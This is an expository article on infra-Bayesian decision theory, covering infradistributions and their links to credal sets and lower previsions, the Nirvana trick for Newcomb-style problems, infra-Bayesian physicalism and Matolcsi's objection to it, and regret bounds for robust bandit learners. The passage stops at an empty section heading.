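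A = (0.8, 0.4; 0) and B = (0.5, 0.3; 0.2).

| Payoff on red / black | Value under A | Value under B | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0 / 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 / 0 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 / 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

A bet on red does worst under B, and a bet on black does worst under A. In the last two rows, the constants 0 and 1 have the values 0 and 1, as normalization requires.

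### The conditions on the set

Many different sets of a-measures can agree on the lower expectation of every payoff. Kosoy and Appel represent the belief by the largest such set, which they get by adding every point that doesn't reduce any of these expectations. They describe these points with signed a-measures, or sa-measures. An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in which m may give some worlds negative weight, as long as b is at least as large as the total negative weight. This condition ensures that no payoff between 0 and 1 has a value below 0.

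For example, (−0.2, 0; 0.2) is an sa-measure. Adding it to B gives (0.3, 0.3; 0.4), which assigns every payoff at least as high a value as B does. The sum is an a-measure, but adding a-measures to B cannot produce it, because they cannot reduce the weight of red.

An infradistribution is a nonempty set of sa-measures that satisfies these conditions:

- It is closed and convex.
- It is upper complete, meaning that adding any sa-measure to a point in the set gives another point in the set.
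- Its minimal points are a-measures. A point is minimal if it is not the sum of another point in the set and a nonzero sa-measure.
- Its lower expectation is 0 for the constant payoff 0 and 1 for the constant payoff 1.
- Its lower expectation is a uniformly continuous function of the payoff. This holds automatically if finitely many a-measures generate the set.

Kosoy and Appel proved that every point in such a set is a minimal point plus an sa-measure, which may be zero. Since adding an sa-measure never lowers a value, the minimal points are enough to calculate any lower expectation. In the example, the minimal points form the line segment from A to B. Values change linearly along the segment, so the lowest value is always reached at A or B.

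Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, which presents what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. Their program stores only the extremal minimal points, those that are not mixtures of other minimal points. The raw update is linear, so it never creates new extremal minimal points.

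Kosoy and Appel later changed the definition to allow any bounded continuous payoff, including negative ones. A negative weight could then produce a value below 0 however large b was. Upper completion therefore now only increases b, and the set contains no signed measures. They also added a compactness condition for infinite outcome spaces. The classes below belong to this later version.

### Sets and functionals

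A functional is a rule that gives each payoff a number. Every infradistribution defines one, h, where h(f) is the lower expectation of f. The duality theorem states that no information is lost in passing from the set to h. In the original version, h is monotone (a payoff that is at least as high in every world never has a lower value), uniformly continuous and concave, and it gives 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1. Concave means that a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the same mixture of their values. Conversely, every functional with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution:

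{(m, b) : m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f},

where m(f) is the sum of f(w)m(w) over all worlds w and (m, b) ranges over sa-measures.

In the example, let r be the payoff on red and k the payoff on black. A is the plane 0.8r + 0.4k, B is the plane 0.5r + 0.3k + 0.2, and h is the lower of the two at each point. Given only h and the weights (0.5, 0.3), one can recover the constant in B, 0.2, as the largest value of h(f) − 0.5r − 0.3k. The theorem generalizes this, since every continuous concave function is the lower envelope of the planes that lie on or above it. This technique, Legendre–Fenchel duality, is standard in convex analysis, and Appel did not claim that the basic theorems were new.

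A single probability distribution corresponds to a linear h. This is why so much of probability theory has an infra-Bayesian counterpart. One can restate a concept in terms of expectations and then apply it to a concave h. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) shows that for some problems, working with lower expectations leads to more efficient algorithms than working with the dual sets of distributions.

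The functional has to cover payoffs as well as events, because two credal sets can agree on every event and still give a payoff different lower expectations. With three outcomes, consider the credal set with corners (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), in which each outcome's probability ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. The set of all distributions within those limits is larger, since it also contains (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), but it gives every event the same lower and upper probability. A payoff of 1, 0.5 and 0 on the three outcomes has a lower expectation of 0.4 under the smaller set and 0.35 under the larger one. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) avoids this difficulty by considering only credal sets that are fully determined by their lower probabilities on events.

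### Crisp infradistributions and lower previsions

Kosoy and Appel call an infradistribution crisp if

h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) for every constant c and every a ≥ 0.

They proved that this holds exactly when every minimal point has total weight 1 and constant 0, so a crisp infradistribution is a credal set written in another notation.

The equation combines two requirements. First, multiplying a payoff by a factor a must multiply its value by a, which forces every b to be 0. Second, adding c to a payoff must add c to its value, which forces every total weight to be 1. The red-and-black example violates both. Halving the bet on red reduces its value from 0.7 to 0.4 instead of 0.35, and a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 is worth 0.6 instead of 0.5.

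Appel identified crisp infradistributions with the lower previsions in Walley's book. These are lower expectations interpreted as buying prices for bets. Coherence requires, among other things, that no combination of bets bought at these prices guarantees a loss. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* describes Walley's theory as equivalent in expressive power to closed convex sets of finitely additive probabilities. With finitely many outcomes, these are credal sets. On infinite spaces, the two theories differ. Kosoy and Appel use ordinary, countably additive measures, whereas a finitely additive probability can give every natural number probability 0 and the whole set probability 1. Their compactness condition also excludes complete ignorance about which natural number will occur, which Walley's theory allows.

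Walley interprets a lower expectation as a buying price, but the values after an update may not be acceptable prices. In the example, a bet on red is worth 0.7 and a bet on black is worth 0.4, so someone who bought both at those prices would pay 1.1 for a certain return of 1. The values still rank payoffs correctly, because the agent evaluates everything it will receive as a single payoff, and the two bets together are worth 1.

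### Penalties instead of a fixed set

If an infradistribution meets only the requirement about adding constants, each minimal point is a probability distribution P with its own constant c(P). The lower expectation is then

h(f) = min over P of [E_P(f) + c(P)].

Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini gave this formula an axiomatic foundation in 2006, under the name "variational preferences". They interpret c(P) as a penalty that makes some distributions less relevant to the worst case. A credal set is the special case in which its members have a penalty of 0 and all other distributions are excluded.

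Suppose an agent's best guess is that red has probability 0.5. It values a bet by taking the expected payoff under each probability q, adding a penalty of 4(q − 0.5)², and choosing the lowest total. For a bet that pays 1 on red, the lowest total is at q = 0.375, so the bet is worth 0.375 + 0.0625 = 0.4375. If the bet pays only 0.5, the lowest total moves to q = 0.4375 and the bet is worth about 0.234, which is more than half the original value (about 0.219). The agent is therefore less cautious when the stakes are small. This is impossible with a credal set, where halving the payoff always halves the value.

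Financial mathematicians use the same formula with the sign reversed. In Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied's theory, a convex risk measure is the amount of cash that would make a financial position acceptable. Adding one dollar to the position reduces this amount by one dollar, which is the same requirement about constants.

The last column of the table below shows whether Kosoy and Appel proved or asserted each match, or whether it follows from comparing the definitions.

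| Infra-Bayesian term | Older term | Exact difference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infradistribution with one minimal point | Probability distribution | None | Proved by Kosoy and Appel |
| Crisp infradistribution | Credal set | None for finitely many outcomes; a compactness condition applies in infinite spaces | Proved by Kosoy and Appel |
| Crisp infradistribution | Coherent lower prevision (Walley) | Walley allows finitely additive probabilities, discontinuous payoffs and complete ignorance over infinite spaces | Match asserted by Appel; differences inferred from the definitions |
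| Infradistribution whose minimal points all have total weight 1 | Variational preferences (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini) | The economists derive the utility function and the penalty from preferences; Kosoy and Appel start with payoffs | Inferred from the definitions |
| The same | Convex risk measure (Föllmer and Schied) | The sign is reversed, and the measure must give a position of 0 a risk of 0 | Inferred from the definitions |
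| Infradistribution in general | None of the above | Total weights may differ from 1, so a certain payoff c need not be worth c | Inferred from the definitions |

### Mixtures and unions

An agent can combine several hypotheses in two ways. In a probabilistic mixture, each hypothesis has a weight, and each point in the combined set is a weighted average of one point from each hypothesis. The mixture's lower expectation is the same weighted average of the hypotheses' lower expectations. A Knightian union has no weights. It contains the points of all the hypotheses, plus any that the closure conditions add, and its lower expectation is the smallest of the hypotheses' lower expectations.

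Suppose one hypothesis gives red a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and another between 0.5 and 0.9. A bet that pays 1 on red has a lower expectation of 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second. Mixing the hypotheses with equal weights gives the bet a lower expectation of 0.35, while taking their union gives it 0.2. A bet that pays 1 on black has lower expectations of 0.6 and 0.1 under the two hypotheses, so it gets 0.35 under the mixture and 0.1 under the union. Aryal and colleagues allow mixtures and unions to be nested, so an agent can have a prior over hypotheses that each contain Knightian uncertainty, or be unable to choose between several priors.

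Evidence changes the weights in a mixture. A union has no weights, but evidence can still change which of its members gives the worst case. Suppose one distribution gave an observation a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1. If the agent would have received 1 on every other branch, the raw update gives the first distribution a constant of 0.1 and the second a constant of 0.9, so the first determines the worst case for most payoffs. If the agent would have received 0 on those branches, both constants are 0, and the second distribution usually determines the worst case because it gave the observation such a low probability. Appel considered the first result more sensible, since the agent attends to the distribution that predicted what it saw.

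A mixture of hypotheses can have many more extremal points than their union. If ten hypotheses have two extremal points each, their union has at most 20, while their mixture has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate combinations, though many may not be extremal. An agent that needs only the value of a payoff can average the ten lower expectations instead of listing the combinations.

### Ordering beliefs by information

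A union is less informative than its members because it leaves more possibilities open. An intersection is more informative, but it may be empty, as when it would require two different probability distributions to both be exactly true. Domain theory, a branch of mathematics used to define the meaning of computer programs, studies orderings of this kind. When a program prints an endless string of bits, the output starts with no information, and each bit adds some. The complete string is at the top of the ordering, above all its partial versions.

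In 2021 Appel applied domain theory to inframeasures, which are infradistributions without the normalization condition. The set of all probability distributions lies near the bottom of the ordering, and single distributions lie at the top of its crisp part. Appel showed that the inframeasures over a suitable domain also form a domain. Because types in the programming language Haskell are domains, a programmer could in principle represent Knightian uncertainty about any Haskell data type, including types that refer to themselves. Appel offered this as evidence that an implementation might be feasible, but did not write one.

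*A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) orders credal sets in the same direction, with smaller sets higher up. It also allows imprecise events, each defined by a region where the event definitely occurs and a region where it definitely does not, with the rest undecided. Its central result is a map from credal sets to probability intervals that is continuous in the sense of domain theory, so better approximations of a credal set give better approximations of the intervals.

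They also give inference rules for Bayesian updating and prove them sound and complete. In one example, a disease has a prevalence between 1 and 5 percent. A test detects it with probability between 85 and 95 percent and correctly clears healthy people with probability between 90 and 99 percent. After a positive result, the probability of disease lies between 7.9 and 83.3 percent. Calculating with the midpoints gives 33.6 percent, which hides this uncertainty.

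Appel retains the value of every payoff. Edalat and colleagues assign intervals to events, and different credal sets can have the same intervals, as with the three corners above. They also condition each distribution separately, so an agent that chose by the lower ends of their intervals could abandon its plan, as in the coin example. However, their inference rules are much closer to something a computer could use to reason about evidence.

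### When a credal set is enough

A-measures do not make new decision problems expressible if the space of outcomes can be enlarged. Multiplying every number in A and B by 0.75 gives (0.6, 0.3; 0) and (0.375, 0.225; 0.15). Suppose we add two outcomes, one that pays 1 and one that pays 0. If each constant becomes the probability of the outcome that pays 1, and the remaining probability goes to the other, the results are two ordinary distributions, (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0.1) and (0.375, 0.225, 0.15, 0.25). If an agent starts with the credal set they span and learns that the ball is red or black, the infra-Bayesian update returns exactly A and B. The same construction works for every infradistribution with bounded minimal points in the original version.

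A credal set over the original outcomes cannot store the constants that an update can require. An infradistribution stores one for each extremal point, so the agent can forget the excluded branches. This saves a lot of memory in long problems, because a complete plan has to cover every possible history, and 20 observations with two possible results each give more than a million histories.

An agent does not need the extra constants if it chooses only once, or if it can calculate a complete plan at the start and follow it. They are also unnecessary if every distribution in the credal set gives the observation the same probability and the other branches the same expected reward. All the constants are then equal, so renormalization removes them and leaves the credal set that conditioning each member would give. Robust Markov decision processes with rectangular sets avoid the constants by finding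 each worst case separately, and Kosoy's work on bandits uses only credal sets to represent what the learner does not know.

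## Environments that depend on the agent's policy

In the examples so far, the environment responded only to what the agent did. The rewards in COPY and REVERSE HEADS depended on the coin and the agent's answer, not on how the agent would have answered if the coin had landed the other way. Some well-known problems in decision theory are different. One is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The agent may take a closed box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking it alone. But agents who take only the closed box tend to leave with $1,000,000, while agents who take both tend to leave with $1,000.

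Philosophers disagree about the right choice. Updateless decision theory recommends taking one box because it compares whole policies (what the agent would do after every possible history), including their effect on anyone who predicts them. Kosoy and Appel wanted infra-Bayesian agents to behave the same way. This part of their theory has the least precedent in imprecise probability, where the credal set normally doesn't depend on which option the agent is considering.

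### Belief functions

A history is an alternating sequence of actions and observations. An ordinary environment specifies the probability of each possible next observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over histories, so a set of environments gives each policy its own set of distributions.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, which Appel wrote up in 2020, takes this correspondence as the basic object. A belief function Θ assigns to each policy π a nonempty set Θ(π) of a-measures over the histories that can occur under π. If U is the total reward of a history, the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

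min over (m, b) in Θ(π) of [m(U) + b].

Kosoy and Appel prefer belief functions to sets of environments because two different sets can be indistinguishable under every policy. Suppose the agent chooses action 0 or 1 and then observes outcome 0 or 1. The outcome is always 0 in the first environment, always 1 in the second, and equal to the action in a third. In the third environment, an agent that chooses 0 sees what it would see in the first, and an agent that chooses 1 sees what it would see in the second. Adding the third environment to a set containing the first two therefore doesn't change the set of distributions under either policy, so no reward function can distinguish the larger set from the smaller one.

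This redundancy exists only if policies are deterministic. Suppose the agent gets 1 when the outcome differs from the action and 0 otherwise. If it could choose its action by tossing a private coin, it would expect 0.5 in each of the first two environments but 0 in the third.

### The Nirvana trick

A set of ordinary environments does not capture the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the closed box is full in one environment and empty in the other, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty between them. The worst case is $0 for taking only the closed box and $1,000 for taking both, so an agent that follows the maximin rule takes both.

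The Nirvana trick gives each environment a fixed prediction of the agent's actions. If the agent contradicts the prediction, it enters Nirvana, an imaginary state of unbounded reward.

| Policy | Environment that predicts one box | Environment that predicts both | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | unbounded | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | unbounded | $1,000 | $1,000 |

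The worst case is now always a correct prediction, so the agent takes one box. Mixtures of the two environments do not change this, because any mixture includes some probability of Nirvana and so has infinite expected value.

Diffractor uses the name Murphy for the imagined opponent who picks the worst environment. Murphy picks after the agent has fixed its policy, so the environment that determines the guarantee can vary with the policy, even though no single environment depends on it. The general method for handling an environment that does depend on the policy is to make a copy of it for every possible policy, write that policy into the copy as the prediction, and send the agent to Nirvana if it ever departs from the prediction.

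Randomizing would break the infinite version of the trick. If the agent tossed a coin to decide between one box and both, either fixed prediction would be wrong with probability one half, so the plan's guaranteed expected utility would be infinite. This is one reason Kosoy and Appel assume deterministic policies. An agent can still adopt a policy of consulting a random number generator that belongs to the environment, and a hypothesis can allow for a device that is biased, broken or visible to the predictor.

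### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

A hypothesis is a belief function that meets several conditions, most of them adapted from those for infradistributions. It is causal if every a-measure in it comes from running a policy in some member of a fixed set of environments, each of which may have its own weight and constant. COPY and REVERSE HEADS generate a causal hypothesis, and so do the two environments in the table, with Nirvana included.

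One can also remove Nirvana and keep only the a-measures that never lead to it. For Newcomb's problem, this leaves a guaranteed million for taking one box and a guaranteed thousand for taking both. The result is a pseudocausal hypothesis, which contains no Nirvana and satisfies the condition that if an a-measure belongs to Θ(π), and every history it gives positive weight could also occur under π′, then it belongs to Θ(π′). Newcomb's problem satisfies this condition trivially because the two policies share no histories.

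An acausal hypothesis contains no Nirvana and need not satisfy that condition. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gives the example of a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. The small box holds $1. The predictor puts $100 in the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

An agent might take one box when it sees that the large box is full and both when it sees that it is empty. If the fixed prediction is that the agent will take both in either case, the large box is empty, so the agent takes both and gets $1. It never sees the full box, so it can't prove the prediction wrong. With the Nirvana trick, its policy therefore guarantees only $1, the same as always taking both. The history "empty box, take both" could occur under either policy, so the pseudocausal condition requires the agent to consider it under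 both. An acausal hypothesis can leave this history out for the first policy, which then guarantees $100.

A perfect predictor causes this difficulty only if a false prediction can prevent the situation in which the agent would disprove it. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. This problem is pseudocausal because, whatever the prediction, the agent has an even chance of being asked for the money and showing whether the prediction was right.

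### Infinite and finite Nirvana

Now suppose the predictor with transparent boxes makes a mistake 1 percent of the time. Under the false prediction, the large box is full in 1 percent of cases, and the agent reaches Nirvana by taking only that box. If Nirvana is worth N dollars, the agent's expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × N dollars under the false prediction and 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = $99.01 under the correct one. The correct prediction is the worst case only if N is greater than $9,802. This threshold grows without limit as the error rate falls toward zero, so no finite value works for every error rate. An infinite value works for any rate above zero, but at zero the agent never reaches Nirvana, so its value makes no difference.

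In the finite version of the trick, Nirvana gives the maximum reward of 1 on every later step. Let $100 count as a reward of 1, and suppose the agent would otherwise receive nothing after this choice. If the agent discounts each further step by a factor γ, Nirvana is worth γ/(1 − γ). That is 99 for γ = 0.99, which just exceeds the 98.02 required here, but only 9 for γ = 0.9. Infinite reward thus captures predictions about very unlikely or very remote situations, which the finite version can miss. The finite version is mathematically simpler and more closely connected to learning theory. With infinite Nirvana, for example, forming a prior from causal hypotheses requires removing Nirvana, mixing the hypotheses and then putting Nirvana back.

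In some problems, such as the one with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, a false prediction may never be exposed. For these problems, Kosoy and Appel also label some Nirvana outcomes "possible" even though their probability is zero, and count any such outcome as infinitely good. They prove that, with these labels, every acausal hypothesis also has a form that includes Nirvana.

Even acausal hypotheses exclude some kinds of dependence on the policy. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the predictor can fill the box on the condition that it predicts the agent will take one box on each of the next 100 rounds. The condition cannot be that the agent will take one box forever, because a change of policy arbitrarily far in the future would then alter what is in the box today. The proof that a best policy exists requires the effect of future policy on the present to fade as that future becomes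 more distant.

### Whether Nirvana is an added device

Appel, again as Diffractor, later wrote that the Nirvana trick no longer looked like a hack, because it "pops straight out when you make all the math as elegant as possible". A 2020 theorem supports this view by showing that adding Nirvana to a pseudocausal hypothesis in the prescribed way produces a causal one, and that removing it returns the original. The infinite reward is also natural, because deleting every distribution under which the agent might contradict the prediction would give the same minimum. If no distributions remained, the minimum would be infinite by the usual mathematical convention.

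The construction still has to add Nirvana explicitly. *Proofs Theorems 6-8, Propositions 2, 3*, a set of proofs for the theory, adds a state N, which the agent enters whenever its action differs from the scripted one and can never leave. Problems in which a false prediction may never be exposed also require the extra labels. More importantly, the mathematics does not supply the assumption that the predictor is right. Someone who thinks the contents of the box are unrelated to the choice can use the two ordinary environments without Nirvana, and will take both boxes. So Appel is largely right that Nirvana is a natural way to represent a belief that the predictor is accurate, but an agent takes one box only if it already has that belief.

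*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* concedes a related point, describing its treatment of these problems as cheating in a sense, since the agent starts with the correct hypothesis. The harder question is whether an agent could learn that hypothesis by facing the problem repeatedly. (Researchers simulated an infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem in 2026.)

### Hypotheses about computations

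A predictor may work by running the agent's program. To reason about such a predictor, the agent needs beliefs about which computations the world contains. Kosoy and Appel published a theory of such beliefs, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021, and Kosoy explained it in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

Their main motive was to correct a bias in agents whose hypotheses concern only their own actions and observations. An example is the hypothesis that a constant of physics will double if every pixel of the agent's camera shows the same color. This hypothesis is short when stated in terms of observations, so a prior that favors short hypotheses gives it too much credence. It is very long when stated in terms of physics, because it has to describe the camera. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) calls this the problem of privilege.

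A physicalist hypothesis describes the physical world and the results of computations together. Suppose the only computation of interest is a program that outputs 0 or 1. If a lamp lights exactly when the output is 1, a lit lamp is compatible with only one output, so the world contains the answer and the program counts as having run. If nothing in the world depends on the output, the world is compatible with both outputs and the program has not run. In general, a state of the world is compatible with some set α of possible results for all computations, and the smaller α is, the more has been computed. The agent tries to minimize a loss that depends on α and on the true results. The agent's own program is one of the computations, so the agent's choice affects everything that depends on that program's output, including what a predictor does after simulating the program.

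A procedure called the bridge transform turns joint beliefs about physics and computations into beliefs about α. The original version always allowed that every computation might run, perhaps in some detail of the world that the hypothesis did not describe. An agent that minimizes its worst-case loss then treats any computation it dislikes as already running, so running it again cannot make the worst case worse. The agent's loss therefore never increases when more computations run, which is called the monotonicity principle. For a selfish agent, this makes death the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself never does harm, however miserable the copy's life is.

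### Matolcsi's objection

David Matolcsi argues in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* that physicalism is not the only source of the problem. He first assumes that an infra-Bayesian agent expects the worst wherever it has no information. As far as it knows, every quark could contain vast numbers of copies of every possible instance of suffering, so it evaluates its options as if this were true.

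His second premise is that the badness of torturing n perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way grows more slowly than n. He supports this with the example of a computer that simulates someone being tortured and calculates each step twice as a check. The computer has in effect run the simulation twice, but this hardly seems twice as bad. Kosoy accepts the stronger claim that repeating exactly the same experience makes no difference, but Matolcsi's argument needs only slow growth. If badness grows as the square root of n, for example, and a trillion copies already exist, one more adds about 0.0000005 times as much badness as the first.

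Suppose a child gets an ice cream if the agent creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years. By the first premise, the agent assumes that countless copies of the same torture already exist, and by the second, one more adds almost nothing. The worst case contains no hidden copies of the ice cream, because the ice cream is good, so it counts in full and the agent accepts. Matolcsi concludes that the agent acts as if no event had negative value. An ordinary Bayesian in a very large universe might also expect many copies of both events, but would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream.

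Kosoy replied that the conclusion requires Knightian uncertainty broad enough to allow that anything might be simulated somewhere. Physicalism included this assumption because it gave hypotheses convenient properties when the agent moved to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectured that learning requires these properties but was not sure. She also said she was not proposing to build a powerful autonomous AI on her first set of philosophical assumptions.

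The reply correctly identifies the weak premise. A maximin agent expects the worst only within its credal set, so a hypothesis that rules out people hidden in quarks blocks the argument. But no observation could establish that a given computation runs nowhere, so the agent would have to assume this from the start. The objection also doesn't depend on a-measures, since it applies equally to an agent with an ordinary credal set, if that set is equally broad and the agent's values satisfy the second premise.

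*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), whose mathematics Kosoy devised, removes the monotonicity principle from physicalism. It introduces a conservative bridge transform, which roughly assumes that a computation does not run unless the physical hypothesis requires it. An agent can then count an additional instance of torture as a real loss. But the revision also gives up the rule that more information never adds possibilities. For example, suppose there is only one possible physical state, and the agent knows nothing about a program's output. The conservative transform implies that the program does not run. If the agent then narrows its hypothesis to an output of 1, the transform implies that the program does run, which the agent had excluded. Kosoy had suspected that losing this rule matters for learning, but whether it does is unknown because physicalist agents still have no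 learning theory.

### What requires infradistributions

An agent can take one box in Newcomb's problem without using infradistributions. It can describe the problem as a single environment that depends on its policy, calculate that taking one box yields a million and taking both yields a thousand, and take one. With a set of such environments, it can compare policies by their worst cases. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that belief functions select the same policies as this direct comparison, provided that the influence of distant policy changes fades at a common rate across the set. The construction in the proof starts from ordinary probability distributions, each with a constant of 0. So a credal set for each policy is enough, and any theory that evaluates whole policies by their worst case would make the same choices.

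Infradistributions matter if the agent updates partway through. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. After the coin lands heads, an agent that conditions each environment no longer counts the $10,000. Its worst case is −$100 if it pays and $0 if it refuses, so it refuses. The infra-Bayesian update gives the environment where the predictor expects payment a constant of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. Before renormalization, paying is worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 in that environment and infinite in the one where the predictor expects refusal. Refusing is worth $0 in the latter environment, so the agent pays, as it planned. An agent that stored its original policy and followed it would also pay, without any constants.

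Physicalism does require sets of distributions, but not for evaluating policies. If a hypothesis leaves two results of a computation compatible with the physical world, physicalism requires it to allow either result to be the true one, without fixing their probabilities. A single distribution cannot do this because it gives the results definite probabilities, so every computation would count as running.

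## Learning guarantees for agents with sets of probabilities

The infra-Bayesian agents described so far began with the right hypothesis and only had to find the best policy for it. A learner begins with many hypotheses and must act before it knows which is true. Since 2024, Kosoy and her coauthors have proved bounds on how much reward the agent loses while learning. The hypotheses in this work use ordinary credal sets, not a-measures.

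### The robust bandit game

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, in which the learner sees only the outcome of the arm it chose. In a robust bandit, each arm has an unknown credal set of outcomes. The learner knows the arms, the possible outcomes, the number of rounds T and the reward r(x, y) for choosing arm x and getting outcome y. It also knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. In the version of Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, an adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis h* from this class before play begins. Each round then has four steps:

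1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in h*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner gets the reward r(x, y).

Let v(x) be the lower expectation of the reward for arm x under h*, and let V* be the highest v(x) of any arm. The learner's regret is

T·V* − its expected total reward.

The benchmark is therefore the reward that someone who knew h*, but not the adversary's choices, could guarantee. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. A regret of √T, for example, is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

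The adversary's choice in one round does not restrict its later choices, so the credal sets are rectangular across rounds. Rectangular sets cannot represent an unknown quantity that stays the same, so each possible value of that quantity becomes a separate hypothesis. If an urn has a fixed, unknown proportion of red balls, the learner can discover the right proportion from repeated draws. The credal set covers only what may change from round to round. The theory still assumes realizability, but the true hypothesis no longer has to describe the environment completely.

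### The benchmark compared with others

In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. Two roads lead from a residential area, one to a beach and the other to a cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected numbers of leisure trips and of trips on the crossing road are constant but unknown. The split of leisure trips between beach and cinema is unconstrained and may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. The reward is minus the total waiting time. A driver who reaches a light that is red for r seconds and green for g seconds waits r²/(2(r + g)) seconds on average.

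Suppose there are 0.8 units of leisure trips and 0.2 units of trips on the crossing road, which meets a light at both intersections. The table gives the total waiting time under three settings, each with a cycle of 60 seconds.

| Green time for beach road / cinema road | All leisure trips to the beach | All to the cinema | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 40 / 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
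| 40 / 20 | 6 | 14 | 14 |

The second setting has the best guarantee. If the crossing road had 0.4 units of traffic, the first setting would be better (12 against 13.3), so the learner has to find out how much traffic there is.

In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, or at least a fixed mean. That assumption fails here because the weather and the films change. The adversarial version drops it and measures regret against the best single arm in hindsight. If everyone went to the beach all season, the third setting would have given a waiting time of 6. A learner that always used the second setting would have no regret by the robust benchmark, but a regret of 2 per day against the best arm in hindsight.

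The hindsight benchmark is more demanding, and an algorithm that meets it also has low robust regret, since the arm with the best guarantee earns at least V* per round on average. Kosoy and Pathak observe that adversarial algorithms therefore already handle finitely many arms. Exp3, a standard one, has regret of order √(nT) with n arms, up to logarithmic factors. With infinitely many arms, adversarial theory requires the day's reward to depend on the arm in some regular way, such as linearly. This condition can fail, because drivers may switch abruptly from beach to cinema when a red light exceeds some length, and the results of one setting then need not indicate what a similar one would have produced that day. The robust bandit requires only that the credal set depend on the arm in a regular way.

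Agnostic learning makes no assumption about the environment and competes with the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that regret in agnostic bandits grows with the square root of the number of strategies, and that infinite classes are often impossible to learn. Robust bandits assume more, because some hypothesis in the class must be true, and they compare the learner with a lower benchmark. (Whether that benchmark asks too little is a separate question.)

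The benchmark becomes stricter if the class contains a more specific hypothesis that is also true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, note that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis does about as well as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis. For example, if at least nine tenths of the leisure trips always go to the beach, and the class includes that hypothesis, the worst case for the third setting falls from 14 to 6.8. The learner must then match 6.8 instead of 8.

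### Linear hypotheses and optimism

With infinitely many arms, the learner has to generalize from the arms it has tried. In Kosoy's thesis, which uses the name "imprecise bandits", a hypothesis is a vector of unknown numbers, and each arm's credal set consists of the distributions that satisfy certain linear equations. The coefficients depend linearly on the hypothesis but may vary with the arm in any continuous way. In the traffic example, one equation sets the expected total of beach and cinema trips equal to an unknown constant.

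Her algorithm, IUCB, adapts the upper confidence bound method for ordinary bandits. That method estimates each arm's mean reward, adds a margin for uncertainty and plays the arm with the highest total. With 10,000 rounds and rewards between −1 and 1, one standard margin is about 1.2 after 25 trials of an arm and 0.3 after 400. If the optimistic estimate is correct, the learner has picked the best arm. Otherwise, the result corrects the estimate. IUCB chooses its hypothesis optimistically in the same way, but assumes the worst case for whatever the hypothesis doesn't specify.

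Kosoy proved that its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the dimension Z of the hypothesis space, the number of equations W and two geometric quantities, but not on the number of arms or outcomes. She also proved lower bounds in special cases to test how much regret must grow with Z and the geometric quantities. Appel and Kosoy later reduced a factor of Z² in the upper bound to Z, which matches the linear dependence for ordinary linear bandits.

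Regret can be much smaller if there is a gap. In an ordinary bandit, the gap is the difference in expected reward between the best arm and the next best. With a suitable definition of the gap for robust bandits, IUCB's regret grows only logarithmically with T. There is no such theorem for adversarial bandits. This logarithmic bound applies to repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs. Other researchers had argued from experiments that an optimistic algorithm often does better than Exp3 in these games, but they had no theorem to explain it. Kosoy's theorem is about IUCB rather than their algorithm, so it explains their finding only indirectly.

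### A general measure of difficulty

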